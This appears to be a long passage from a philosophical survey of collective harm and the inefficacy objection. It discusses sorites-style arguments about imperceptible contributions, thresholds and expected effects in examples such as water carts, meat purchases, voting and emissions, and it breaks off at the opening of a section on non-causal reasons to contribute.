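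McMahan reaches a different conclusion if the bystander must kill all the Harmless Torturers or none. She may then kill them all, as she could have in the Bad Old Days, because in both cases killing the same thousand guilty people saves a thousand innocent people from agony. She may also kill one Harmless Torturer if his death would stop 99 others from pressing their buttons, since every victim's suffering would then fall by a tenth. In McMahan's view of these cases, concentrated and dispersed harms justify the same defence if the resulting distribution of harm is the same, but not if only the totals are equal.

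The number of victims also matters. If a thousand torturers each give a tiny shock to the same person, McMahan thinks nobody may kill any of them to protect her, even if killing them all would spare her the whole eight hours of pain. Together they would lose between 30,000 and 50,000 years of life. He also thinks that how serious a wrong is depends partly on how badly off the victims are. In one of his variants, each agent causes the same total pain as a Harmless Torturer, but gives two shocks to each of five hundred people, whose overall suffering is half as intense. He tentatively judges this slightly less wrong. If he is right, we cannot measure how wrong an act is just by adding up the pains it causes.

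Refusing to add small effects together also creates a problem. Suppose the bystander can kill any number of the Harmless Torturers. Each further death would reduce the victims' pain only trivially, so it always seems better to kill one fewer, and repeating this reasoning leads us to kill none. But killing none leaves a thousand innocent people in agony, which McMahan finds unacceptable. He concludes that there is a range of permissible numbers, with vague limits and no best number within it. This resembles Otsuka's loop, but here every pain is perceptible. To avoid such loops, we must accept both that small effects are real and that enough of them can outweigh a large loss to one person.

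Unlike the bystander, each giver in the desert is weighing slight relief for a thousand men against only a pint of water that he can easily spare. Even someone who would never let small benefits outweigh a death can agree that these benefits are worth a pint of water, if every man really does suffer a little less.

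## Whether a vague scale must contain a step that matters

Someone who thinks that a benefit has to be felt can still reject the sceptic's argument by denying that every step goes unfelt. They might argue that a man who has drunk a whole pint feels much better than he would have after a tenth of one, so at least one of the nine hundred pints contributed in between must have made a difference he could feel. But similar reasoning about other gradual changes leads to the sorites paradox.

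The *sorites paradox* takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and if some number of grains does not make a heap, neither does one more. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle requires an ordered series whose neighbouring members differ only slightly or not detectably, and a word that applies at one end but not at the other. The water cart meets these conditions. The men are in severe thirst with a hundred pints in the cart and are not with a thousand, yet it seems that one more pint could never end their severe thirst.

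### The argument from the victim's reports

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that the sceptic's cases, in which many acts together cause agony but no single act affects how anyone feels, are impossible. He concedes that consequentialists would be in trouble if such cases could occur. He does not appeal to imperceptible pain, which he finds hard to take seriously.

In Kagan's version of the torture machine, a thousand people each control one switch connected to the same victim. He feels no pain when every switch is off (setting 0) and extreme pain when every switch is on (setting 1,000). Suppose that each setting feels the same to him as the one before. If we ask him at setting 0 whether he is in pain, he says no. Setting 1 feels the same, so he must say no again, and so on at every later setting. At setting 1,000 he would still say no, although he is in agony. Kagan concludes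 that at least one setting must feel different from the one before.

The argument works even if the series begins with some pain. For any two settings that the victim can tell apart, we can ask him at each point between them whether he is at the lower one rather than the higher. His answer has to change somewhere. We could ask the men in the desert a similar question about a hundred pints and a thousand.

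Kagan expects a subtler change than a sudden shift from comfort to pain. The victim might start to hesitate, report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, or be able to tell setting 66 from setting 67 only by comparing each with setting 0. Kagan counts such differences as perceivable. For readers who disagree, he offers another description, suggested by Caspar Hare, on which the two settings feel different although the victim cannot perceive the difference. The sceptic claims that one more contribution never makes a detectable difference, and that only detectable differences can make someone worse off. The first claim is false on Kagan's description and the second on Hare's.

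In "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011), Nefsky replies that Kagan has repeated the sorites reasoning and mistaken it for a proof. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, sets out the exchange. Nefsky's complaint about the reports is that pain increases gradually while the victim can only say yes or no. He has to change his answer at some point, but this need not be a point at which his feelings change. Without the reports, the argument becomes:

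1. The victim is not in pain at setting 0.
2. Suppose he can never feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Then if he is not in pain at one setting, he is not in pain at the next.
3. Therefore he is not in pain at setting 1,000.

The conclusion is false, so Kagan rejects the assumption that neighbouring settings never feel different. But a parallel argument would prove that a single grain can turn something that is not a heap into a heap. Nefsky argues that the two ends of a series can be very different without any particular step making the difference. If we accept this about heaps, we need a reason to deny it about pain.

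In a footnote, Kagan anticipates the comparison with a heap. He says that some added grain must make a perceptible difference to the pile, because the first and last piles look different, but that this grain need not turn the pile into a heap. He therefore needs no exact point at which the word "pain" begins to apply. The version of his argument that uses the victim's reports has one advantage over the heap, because a recording of the answers would show the first setting at which the victim said something other than "no".

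The recording would show a change in what the victim says, but to infer a change in what he feels, Kagan must assume that settings which feel the same always produce the same answer. A victim who has to choose between two words might switch at setting 120 on one run and at 131 on another. Counting his answers over many runs would deal with this variation, but not with the earlier worry that a bodily cue might affect a man's guesses without affecting how his thirst feels. Elga's lottery avoids the problem because it does not rely on extending a description from each setting to the next.

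A blog post, *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), argues that Nefsky's examples describe precise facts in vague words. Whether a fish population has a "healthy" ability to replenish itself is vague, but the number of fish is not. The number a lake can lose before its stock fails may depend on luck and be impossible to discover, but the post points out that neither makes it indeterminate. An earlier post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), holds that in all such cases either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones.

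This is convincing for the fish, but less so for the torture victim. The precise quantity in his case is the current, which Kagan thinks is morally irrelevant unless the victim feels it. If felt pain is also a precise quantity that rises with the current, every switch adds some pain, as Parfit believed, and we do not need a separate argument that one of them must. If felt pain is not precise, exact facts about the current do not settle whether a particular switch makes the pain worse.

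### What theories of vagueness imply

Nefsky shows that Kagan has not proved his conclusion, but not that it is false. Gunnemyr asks what the leading theories of vagueness imply about it.

On the *epistemic* view, vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. Some particular pint therefore ends the men's severe thirst, and we do not know which one. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks the boundary depends on how speakers use the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to work out.

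*Three-valued logic* adds a value between true and false, often called "indefinite". As the cart fills, "the men are in severe thirst" goes from true to indefinite, and later to false. This theory replaces one sharp boundary with two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that our reasons for doubting the single boundary apply equally to these two.

*Supervaluationism* treats vagueness as indecision about what our words mean. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the words exact, and false if it is false on all of them. Suppose "severe thirst" can acceptably be defined as ending at any whole number of pints from 401 to 600. On each of these 200 definitions, exactly one pint ends the men's severe thirst, so it is true that some pint does. The 500th pint ends it on one definition but not on the other 199, so "the 500th pint ends it" is neither true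 nor false. The same holds for every other pint in the range. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that some pint ends the men's severe thirst, even though it is not true of any particular pint that it does.

All these theories reject the premise that one more step never makes the difference. Gunnemyr mentions other responses to the paradox. Peter Unger accepted that there are no heaps, Bertrand Russell held that arguments with vague words are neither valid nor invalid, and Michael Dummett concluded that vague words are incoherent. Unger's response, applied to the torture machine, would mean the victim is never in extreme pain. Gunnemyr thinks rejecting the premise about single steps has less serious drawbacks than any of these responses.

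*Making a vague difference* (2024), the journal version of the argument, concludes that this does not vindicate Kagan, although it seems to. The theories imply that our concept of pain has a boundary, but not that the victim can perceive it. Suppose that on the epistemic view the 500th pint ends severe thirst, and that English speakers then start to use "severe thirst" a little more freely, so that the boundary moves to the 510th pint. The men in the desert feel no different, and a giver with the 500th pint could hardly lose his reason to pour it because English usage has changed.

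Kagan's comparison of each setting with setting 0 looks more promising, because it concerns what the victim can tell apart and not only how we use a word. There would have to be a first setting that feels different from 0. Gunnemyr replies that "feels different from 0" may have borderline cases too. Perhaps setting 66 clearly feels the same as 0, setting 70 clearly feels different, and there is no fact of the matter about whether the settings between them feel different. There may not even be a first borderline setting, because it can be indeterminate which settings are borderline, and also indeterminate which settings are borderline cases of "borderline".

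Erik Carlson and Alastair Norcross tried to end this regress by grouping together all settings that are indeterminate at any level. Any setting outside the group would then have no indeterminacy, and the group would have a sharp boundary. Gunnemyr objects by imagining a victim with buttons for "yes", "no" and "indeterminate". We ask him whether the current setting feels different from 0, then whether that is indeterminate, then whether *that* is indeterminate, and so on. He truthfully presses "indeterminate" every time, so he never confirms indeterminacy at any level, and his setting does not belong to the group.

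This victim is hard to make sense of. If "indeterminate" is his truthful answer to the opening question, he ought to answer "yes" when we ask whether the answer to that question is indeterminate. Gunnemyr could say that the victim presses the button to refuse to classify the setting, but then his pressing it no longer shows that indeterminacy continues without end. Even if Carlson and Norcross are right, they have shown only that some switch makes a difference the victim can detect by comparing settings with 0. As Gunnemyr points out, if each such difference is tiny, a great many of them are needed to add up to agony.

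Gunnemyr discusses vagueness in language but not the possibility that the world itself is indeterminate. If it is, there might be no fact about whether a man's thirst is less bad with 500 pints in the cart than with 499, however exactly we defined our words. The objection about how people talk would then not apply, because the indeterminacy would be in the thirst itself. Even so, if every way of settling the open facts would put the change at some pint, we can say that some pint makes a difference, though no particular pint determinately does. Someone who thinks nothing could settle those facts need not accept even that.

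It also would not be enough for a giver to know that some step matters, because his own pint may not be that step. *Thresholds in Ethics*, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's description of a Swedish research project, lists as an open question what further conditions would let us infer that *every* individual act makes a difference to welfare.

### Finite and infinite series

Some arguments by small steps fail for a reason unrelated to vagueness. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, describes the mistake of assuming that an endless series of decreasing quantities must eventually reach any given lower quantity. If you take a quarter of a pint from a full pint, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the amount left falls every time but never reaches half a pint.

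Broome finds this fallacy in one of Temkin's arguments against transitivity, which uses a series of pains that starts with torture and becomes less intense at each step. Temkin assumes the series reaches the discomfort of a hangnail, but it could level off well above that. Broome finds the same fallacy in a late argument by Parfit, which starts with a population with very good lives and repeatedly substitutes a larger population with slightly worse lives, until the lives are barely worth living. The quality of the lives might never fall that far.

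The torture machine and the water cart do not involve this mistake. The machine has a thousand switches, and the victim is in agony when the last one is on. Likewise, nine hundred more pints take the cart from a hundred pints to a thousand. Broome himself says the inference is sound for quantities in discrete units. If a thousand steps are too coarse to be imperceptible, Kagan suggests ten thousand or a million, but those series are also finite. Other writers have tried to repair Parfit's argument by assuming that a finite series of substitutions is enough. Broome thinks this assumption is indefensible, but we do not need it for the cart, because we can count the pints.

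Kagan would face a different problem with a machine whose dial turns smoothly. There would always be another position between any two, so no position would have an immediate neighbour to compare it with. This problem doesn't arise when separate people each add one contribution, because there is always a next contribution.

### Deciding without a fact of the matter

Suppose a giver finds 499 pints in the cart and knows that no one will add more after him. Suppose also that what matters is ending the men's severe thirst, and that it still ends at any number from 401 to 600 pints, depending on which acceptable definition of "severe thirst" we use. Then it is indeterminate whether his pint would do any good.

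On the epistemic view, someone deciding whether to give a pint of water can treat the location of the boundary as ordinary uncertainty. If he has no reason to favour any of the 200 possible boundaries, his pint has a 1 in 200 chance of ending the severe thirst of a thousand men. The expected effect equals ending it for five men, which is easily worth a pint of water.

If there is no hidden boundary, the giver is not missing any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases in which we lack the means to answer a question from those in which the question itself is incomplete. In the second kind, the giver could not find out whether his pint matters however much he learned about thirst, so it is unclear why he should think in terms of chances.

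He could follow a permissive rule, on which an act is wrong only if it is determinately worse than the alternative. This rule would allow him to keep his pint, but it would also allow him to do so at any other number of pints, since there is no number at which one more determinately ends the men's severe thirst. The rule would therefore lead back to the sceptic's conclusion.

He could instead follow a cautious rule and avoid any act that is not determinately at least as good as the alternative. Under this rule, he should pour his pint if it has no other use. But suppose he could use it to end the severe thirst of one man outside the cart's reach. Pouring is then worse on 199 definitions and far better on the remaining one. Neither option is determinately at least as good as the other, so he breaks the rule whatever he does.

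A better approach is to give each definition some weight and treat the weights as if they were probabilities. With equal weights, the pint in the cart counts for as much as relief for five men, so he should pour it even if he could help the one man outside instead. The weights do not measure how likely anything is, though, and we have no obvious reason to make them equal. Still, unlike the other rules, this approach takes the size of the benefit into account. A 2026 proposal is based instead on the *security* of the outcome, meaning how much circumstances would have to change for the outcome not to occur.

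### One person who takes every step

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who goes up the whole scale by himself. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may try out different settings, but he must then either stay at his previous setting or move up by one, and he can never go back down. He gets $10,000 for each increase and cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so it seems reasonable to take the money every time. But at setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that, in White's (2017) account of the case, he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off.

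He prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a loop like Otsuka's. The loop disappears if each setting has a fixed value for him. Suppose every payment adds one unit of value and the pain at setting *n* subtracts *n*²/500 units.

| Final setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
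| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 300 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

Moving from setting *n* to the next costs (2*n* + 1)/500 units, which is more than the payment from setting 250 onwards, so he should stop at 250. Whatever the numbers, the costs of the individual steps must add up to the total cost, so if the total cost is greater than the total payment, at least one step must cost more than it pays. This does not depend on what he says or notices, but someone who denies that each setting has a fixed value can reject the calculation.

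Quinn's advice does not depend on such a calculation. The self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. He doesn't need to find the exact point where the bargain turns bad. In the example, stopping fifty settings too early or too late leaves him only five units worse off.

He can follow this advice because he makes all the choices himself. He also receives both the money and the pain, and he can use the free trials to compare setting 0 with setting 300 before he goes further. If he ends in agony, the whole series is his own doing, so the sceptic can call him irrational without finding fault with any single step, just as she can condemn a torturer who turns one victim's switch a thousand times.

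When a thousand people each control one switch, nobody has a series of choices to plan. Someone who thinks 250 switches are enough can leave his own off, but he cannot stop the others, and the person who flips the 251st breaks no plan of his own. The victim is also not paid, so the reason for letting the self-torturer go up to setting 250 does not justify flipping even the first switch on Kagan's machine.

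A group can do something like what Quinn recommends if its members agree on a limit. The fishermen could set a total catch safely below the level at which the stock might fail, even without knowing exactly what that level is. Each man would then have a definite share, and anyone who exceeded it would break the agreement even if his extra fish made no difference to the stock. Without an agreement, each fisherman decides only about his own catch, often without knowing how much the others will take.

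## Small chances of making a large difference

Suppose the driver in the desert takes only full barrels. Each barrel holds a hundred pints, and any water left over evaporates. A giver's pint now does nothing for the thousand men unless it completes a barrel. If it does, a hundred of them who would have had nothing to drink get a pint each, which they certainly notice.

A giver who doesn't know how many others will pour can't be sure that his pint is useless. When the others have finished, the last barrel could contain anything from 0 to 99 pints. If all hundred amounts are equally likely, he has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the barrel and so delivering a hundred pints, which makes the expected effect of his pint one pint. More generally, if every T contributions trigger a benefit of T units, one contribution has an expected effect of 1/T × T = 1 unit. This is also the average effect when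 every barrel is full. Because T cancels, making the barrels larger does not weaken the reason to pour.

Utilitarians have often used this calculation to argue against buying factory-farmed meat. In 1980, Peter Singer argued that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens is worth as much as the certainty of saving ten. Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argued similarly, and Kagan added that a shopper does not need to know what T is. Budolfson quotes all three in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018) and argues that their reasoning is invalid.

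Budolfson also quotes Allan Gibbard's explanation of why the average appears here. The total effect of *n* acts is the effect of the first, plus the effect of the second given the first, and so on up to the last. If you are equally likely to be at any place in this series, the expected effect of your act is the total divided by *n*. For this calculation to apply, a giver must know too little about the total to predict how full the last barrel will be, but he doesn't have to think that every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely.

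Suppose he expects about 850 others to pour, so the last barrel will probably be about half full. The table shows how his expected effect depends on the precision of this estimate, assuming his uncertainty is normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of his estimate | Chance of completing a barrel | Expected effect |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 givers | 1 in 101 | 0.99 pints |
| 30 givers | 1 in 151 | 0.66 pints |
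| 20 givers | about 1 in 570 | 0.18 pints |
| 10 givers | about 1 in 3 million | 0.00003 pints |

With a standard deviation of 50, the giver knows a good deal about the total, but his expected effect is still almost exactly the average. With a standard deviation of 10, his expected effect is close to zero. Precise knowledge can also raise it. If he expected 899 others to pour, again with a standard deviation of 10, he would have a 1 in 25 chance of completing the ninth barrel and an expected effect of four pints.

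### Aid agencies and paper T-shirts

Cullity had already doubted that the calculation applies to aid agencies. Suppose that you donate a thousandth of the cost of a food consignment that would save a thousand lives. The calculation gives your donation an expected effect of one life saved. But agencies buy food in bulk, after estimating the overall need, the money they are likely to raise and the contingency funds they can draw on. If your donation doesn't arrive, Cullity argues, they will make up the shortfall by raising more money or saving on administration, as they would for a much larger shortfall. On this view, you have no chance of triggering a consignment.

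Cullity accepts that donors collectively affect how much food an agency sends. If a thousand donations together raise the chance of another consignment from zero to one, some of them must individually raise that chance, even if no exact sum triggers an order. To be sure that your donation has no effect, you would need to know that it isn't one of those.

Budolfson's objection allows for thresholds. He imagines Richard, who sells cheap paper T-shirts and prints 20,000 at the start of every month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the leftover shirts to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next. A customer who knows this wonders what effect buying one shirt will have on production.

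Crossing the threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so the simple calculation gives 1/5,000 × 5,000, or one extra shirt. Budolfson says the right answer is essentially zero. Suppose the customer's estimate of other people's purchases follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. Sales then fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95 per cent of the time. The customer triggers the larger print run only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, which has a chance of about 1 in 82 billion. The expected effect is that chance multiplied by 5,000 shirts, or about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

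That figure depends on unusual months being extremely rare. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the shirts come into fashion, in which case other sales are equally likely to be any number from 16,001 to 21,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 is then at least 1 in 500,000, and the expected effect rises to about a hundredth of a shirt. This is still far below the average, but more than 100,000 times the previous figure.

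Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have buffers like Richard's surplus. For example, shops and wholesalers sell leftover meat to pet food makers. He argues that these buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He compares them to a candidate's reliable lead in an election, which makes a decisive vote extremely unlikely even if it is modest.

Budolfson also argues that buffers can reduce the chance of an effect without making the effect correspondingly larger. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford and feed them less when conditions worsen. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, the number of animals would hardly change. He adds that this is uncomfortable for utilitarians, because farmers could deliberately breed and waste more animals so that no single purchase mattered. Their customers would then do nothing wrong on utilitarian grounds,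 although the farmers were causing even more suffering.

### What a shopper would have to know

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden accepts that nobody can prove by reasoning alone that an act's expected effect equals the average effect, since the expected effect depends on the evidence available to the person acting. But Hedden thinks that people who buy chicken know much less than Richard's customer, who knows both the threshold and the usual sales. Most shoppers know neither how many chickens other people will buy nor how many purchases it would take to change production. They may know that buffers exist, but a buffer only moves the thresholds further apart, and the calculation already allows for distant thresholds.

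Hedden points out a gap in this reply in a footnote. If a producer had designed the buffer to keep the threshold and the total apart, you could know that they are likely to be far apart without knowing either one. Hedden doubts that this is true of chickens, because many producers compete in a changing market and none controls the total. It seems more likely to be true of an aid agency, which holds reserves so that a shortfall in donations will not reduce the food it sends.

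Even then, a shortfall that the agency covers now can make a difference later. If it draws on its reserves this year, it has less for the next emergency. Hedden makes a similar point against Budolfson's example of the ranchers. They may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to the price, but lower profits leave them with less to invest next year and may persuade some of them to switch to sheep.

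In the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell questions whether demand is predictable enough for Budolfson's argument, which requires us to be confident that consumption will stay well away from the next threshold. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should expect that others may be considering it too, and is unlikely to know how many will. Chappell has also argued that if too few people are considering this to exhaust the buffer, they could not change production even by acting together, but if there are enough of them, each has less reason to be confident that the buffer will hold.

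A purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is smaller than the average effect. As Hedden notes, if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only about a hundredth of a chicken to production in expectation. But an expected effect of a hundredth of a T-shirt would hardly matter to anyone.

McMullen and Halteman (2018) argue in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that meat production does respond to shoppers. They distinguish stock that runs down from waste that stays the same whatever people buy. If a grocer orders chickens in batches of 50 and reorders when a batch has gone, every fiftieth purchase triggers an order for 50 more. The stock only sets the threshold T. A shopper cannot infer from constant waste, such as chickens that spoil in transit, how close the next order is.

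McMullen and Halteman also think the ranchers' behaviour is what we should expect in a competitive industry. When the price falls, most farmers produce as much as before and absorb the loss. Those who were barely making a living leave the business or fail to get a contract for their next flock. The number of animals can therefore fall even if most farms never change their output. They expect this fall to take between six months and a year. Because profit margins are low, they also expect competition to keep waste as small as firms can afford to make it.

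McMullen and Halteman also use their figures to answer a different sceptic, Ted Warfield, who observed that paying a phone bill supports factory farms too, since phone company employees buy chicken. They estimate that about $75 of a $100 phone bill becomes wages, of which about 2 per cent, or $1.50, goes on extra food. Households spend little of any increase in their food budgets on meat and eggs, so spending on those products rises by about 1.6 cents. Someone who spends the $100 on chicken therefore puts more than 6,000 times as much money into the industry. Even on the estimates least favourable to their argument, the ratio is 28.

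These figures compare amounts of money and don't measure how many fewer chickens farmers will raise. That number depends partly on how other shoppers respond. Warfield also worries that when some people buy less meat, the price falls and others buy more. Suppose that a 1 per cent fall in price leads farmers to produce 2 per cent less and other shoppers to buy 1 per cent more. In a standard model of supply and demand, each chicken that someone stops buying then reduces production by two-thirds of a chicken. The true fraction could be higher or lower, but it would be close to zero only if production responded far less to price than other people's purchases do, even in the long run.

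The dispute is not settled. *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) concludes from the available evidence that a shopper probably makes no direct difference. Singer and Kagan could agree, since an act that probably changes nothing can still have a large expected effect. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* goes further and concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Nobody in this debate has measured the effect of a single purchase, and it is hard to see how anyone could in such noisy markets. McMullen and Halteman's economic argument makes an expected effect of zero unlikely, but it does not establish that the expected effect equals the average.

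### The chance of casting a decisive vote

Elections are easier to study because officials count the votes and everyone knows the threshold, but estimates of the chance that one vote will be decisive still vary enormously. A common method, the *binomial model*, treats each vote as an independent coin toss. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250 if the coin is fair and close to zero if it is slightly biased.

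*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) discusses an example from Jason Brennan. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the US presidential election of 2004, and each has a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting the better candidate. Her victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, but the expected value of a vote for her is about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. If each voter's chance of supporting her is exactly 50 per cent instead, the expected value rises to over a million dollars.

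Barnett argues that the binomial model makes the result seem far too certain. When millions of people toss coins independently, the deviations almost cancel out. In Brennan's example, the standard deviation of the candidate's share of the vote is less than five thousandths of a percentage point, and her half-point lead is more than a hundred times as large. Real forecasts are often wrong by more than half a point. Barnett reports that other models, and studies of past results, give much higher chances of a decisive vote, often around 1/N, where N is the number of citizens. Ties in large elections are so rare that some of these studies count each election decided by fewer than a hundred votes as a hundredth of a decisive vote.

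Barnett also gives an argument that does not need a detailed model. Suppose there are a million other voters, Daisy leads in the polls, and her opponent Donald has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning.

1. *Narrow Upsets.* If the leading candidate fails to win a majority, there is at least a one-half chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent. There is therefore at least a 5 per cent chance that Daisy gets between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote.
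2. *Partial Unimodality.* The leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. Daisy could get between 45 and 50 per cent in about 50,000 ways, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others.
3. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, or one in a million.

In general, if Donald has a chance *u* of an upset, the chance of a decisive vote is at least about 10*u*/N. Barnett supports the first premise with twelve upsets in US Senate races between 2010 and 2018. In eleven of them, the losing favourite came within ten points.

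He combines this with the size of the stakes. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that makes or breaks a tie is worth half the difference between the two results. Let *b* be the average benefit to each citizen of electing the better candidate. With a chance of 1/N, the expected value of a vote is ½ × *b*N × 1/N, or *b*/2, so the size of the electorate cancels out, as T did. The US government raises about $10,000 a year in tax per citizen. If one candidate would spend it 5 per cent more efficiently, *b* is $500 and a vote is worth $250 to the public. This is much more than voting costs most people, though it does not give a purely selfish person a reason to vote.

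Not every voter meets these conditions. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that in a US presidential election, you could decide the result in your state without deciding who becomes president, because the winner may not need your state's electoral votes. In a state that one party dominates, the chance of an upset may also be far below 10 per cent.

A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If you are 60 per cent sure, and choosing wrongly would do as much harm as choosing rightly would do good, the expected value of your vote is a fifth of what it would be if you were certain. Chappell observes that such doubts have nothing to do with small chances, since they would apply about as strongly to a vote that was certain to be decisive.

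Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept Narrow Upsets but reject Partial Unimodality. Suppose polls put Daisy at 52 per cent but may have missed a group of voters who mostly support Donald. She will get about 48 per cent if they missed the group and about 52 if they didn't, so a result of 48 per cent could be more likely than a tie. The same could happen if a terrorist attack just before the election moved 4 per cent of voters to Donald, or if a religious leader told that many followers to change sides. A close poll could also bring out members of a minority who rarely vote. Liron and Enoch cite evidence that such things happen, including that some polls in 2016 included too few white voters without college degrees.

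Whether such cases reduce the chance of a decisive vote below 1/N depends on how precise the forecast is otherwise. Suppose there are a million other voters, with an 80 per cent chance that Daisy is heading for 52 per cent of the vote and a 20 per cent chance that she is heading for 48. If her actual share then varies around either figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point, Partial Unimodality fails, but the chance of a tie is still about five in a million, five times what Barnett needs. If the standard deviation is half a point, the chance falls to about 1 in 37 million, and his conclusion fails too.

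Barnett could reply that voters rarely know about such peaks in the distribution, so they should treat the peaks as one more source of uncertainty. Liron and Enoch doubt this, partly because voters sometimes do know, especially about elections in their own area. They also suggest, more tentatively, that uncertainty about the probabilities themselves may need different treatment. They have not shown how often Partial Unimodality fails, which they say only further empirical work can settle.

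### Nefsky's dilemma

Emissions are a harder case than chickens or votes. Nefsky argues that the expected-utility approach, which judges an act by its expected effect on everyone's welfare, either excuses people who emit far too much or condemns people who emit very little. Ms. Lavish, who has a heated pool and flies often, is an example of someone who emits far too much.

A woman goes for a Sunday drive along a scenic road for pleasure. Her drive might happen to bring total greenhouse gas up to an amount that triggers further floods or droughts. Budolfson argues in an unpublished paper that this would make essentially no difference, because so many other people are emitting that the total would reach the same amount an instant later without her. John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing could affect where a storm strikes or how severe it is.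 Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the chances cancel out.

She allows one exception. If global emissions eventually peak, they could do so exactly at a threshold that the world would never have crossed without Lavish's drive. But this is so unlikely that the expected harm may be less than the pleasure Lavish gets from driving. If so, the approach leads to the sceptic's conclusion.

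This may dismiss the change in timing too quickly. Suppose people emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 1,270 tonnes a second, and the drive emits 20 kilograms. The drive would then bring the threshold forward by about 16 millionths of a second. If crossing the threshold makes life worse for a billion people, the drive adds more than four hours of worse life in total, though no one could notice their share. Whether this total counts depends on whether unnoticeable effects are real and add up. Nefsky denies that a tiny change in a cause of harm must change the harm itself. Nye holds that expected consequences fully account for our moral reasons to reduce emissions.

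Suppose, then, that the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong. Nefsky introduces Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and usually walks, cycles or takes public transport, but occasionally drives her old car to the woods to hike. If her trip emits as much gas as one of Lavish's drives and gives her as much pleasure, the two trips have the same expected utility. Green therefore acts wrongly if Lavish does, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict.

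Green's trip may be a rare treat, but it need not give her more pleasure than Lavish gets from a drive. Lavish may enjoy hers more because she knows the road well. Nefsky also thinks it is permissible for Green to drive even if she could take a bus and drives only for convenience. Adding up Lavish's drives does not distinguish her from Green either, because fifty drives carry fifty times the expected harm of one but also give about fifty times the pleasure. A defender of the approach can still say that Lavish does wrong much more often than Green, but Nefsky replies that Green does nothing wrong at all.

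Nefsky traces the problem to the assumption that each high-emission act is wrong unless there is an important enough reason for it. She thinks we should look instead for an *imperfect obligation*, which requires people to avoid such acts enough of the time without forbidding any particular one. Green satisfies this obligation, and Lavish does not. What counts as enough would depend on the theory. Schwarz (2025) similarly proposes in *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism* that being vegan may be morally good without being obligatory, and suggests that replies to the inefficacy objection may support this view better than the traditional one.

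A committed utilitarian can accept that Green's drive is wrong, as Nefsky acknowledges, so the second half of the dilemma is mainly a problem for people who want a theory that agrees with their judgements about both women. It also does not show that the calculation is mistaken. Green may have a reason to stay at home, with a weight equal to the expected harm of her trip, even if morality does not require her to act on it.

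### When someone else would have stepped in

Uncertainty about thresholds doesn't help if someone else would have done the same thing anyway. In Cullity's example, a rescue party needs a certain number of people, and you know that if you refuse to join, somebody else will take your place. This is *pre-emption*, in which one person produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Cullity takes the ordinary view that you do benefit the people you help to rescue. But the expected effect of joining, like Parfit's C6, counts only the difference you make, and here you make none.

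In practice, you can seldom be certain that someone will replace you. Suppose that the rescue party will save ten people, that it can't set out without a full team, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would take your place. Joining then saves one life in expectation. If your replacement could otherwise save two people elsewhere, joining also frees him to do so, which adds 1.8 expected lives. You would have to compare this total of 2.8 with what you could do elsewhere.

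Pre-emption can also defeat the calculation for the barrels. Suppose that when a barrel is partly filled, the driver goes from tent to tent until someone tops it up, and that he always finds someone. A giver who doesn't know how full the last barrel will be may still have a 1 in 100 chance of completing it. Even so, if he keeps his pint, the men will drink just as much, but someone else will have to give a pint in his place. The same is true when an aid agency makes up for a missing donation by appealing to other donors.

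## Reasons to contribute that do not depend on making a difference

If the sceptic is right, another pint has no chance of relieving anyone once the cart holds a hundred pints. Those who still think the giver should add his pint must then find a reason other than the difference it makes.

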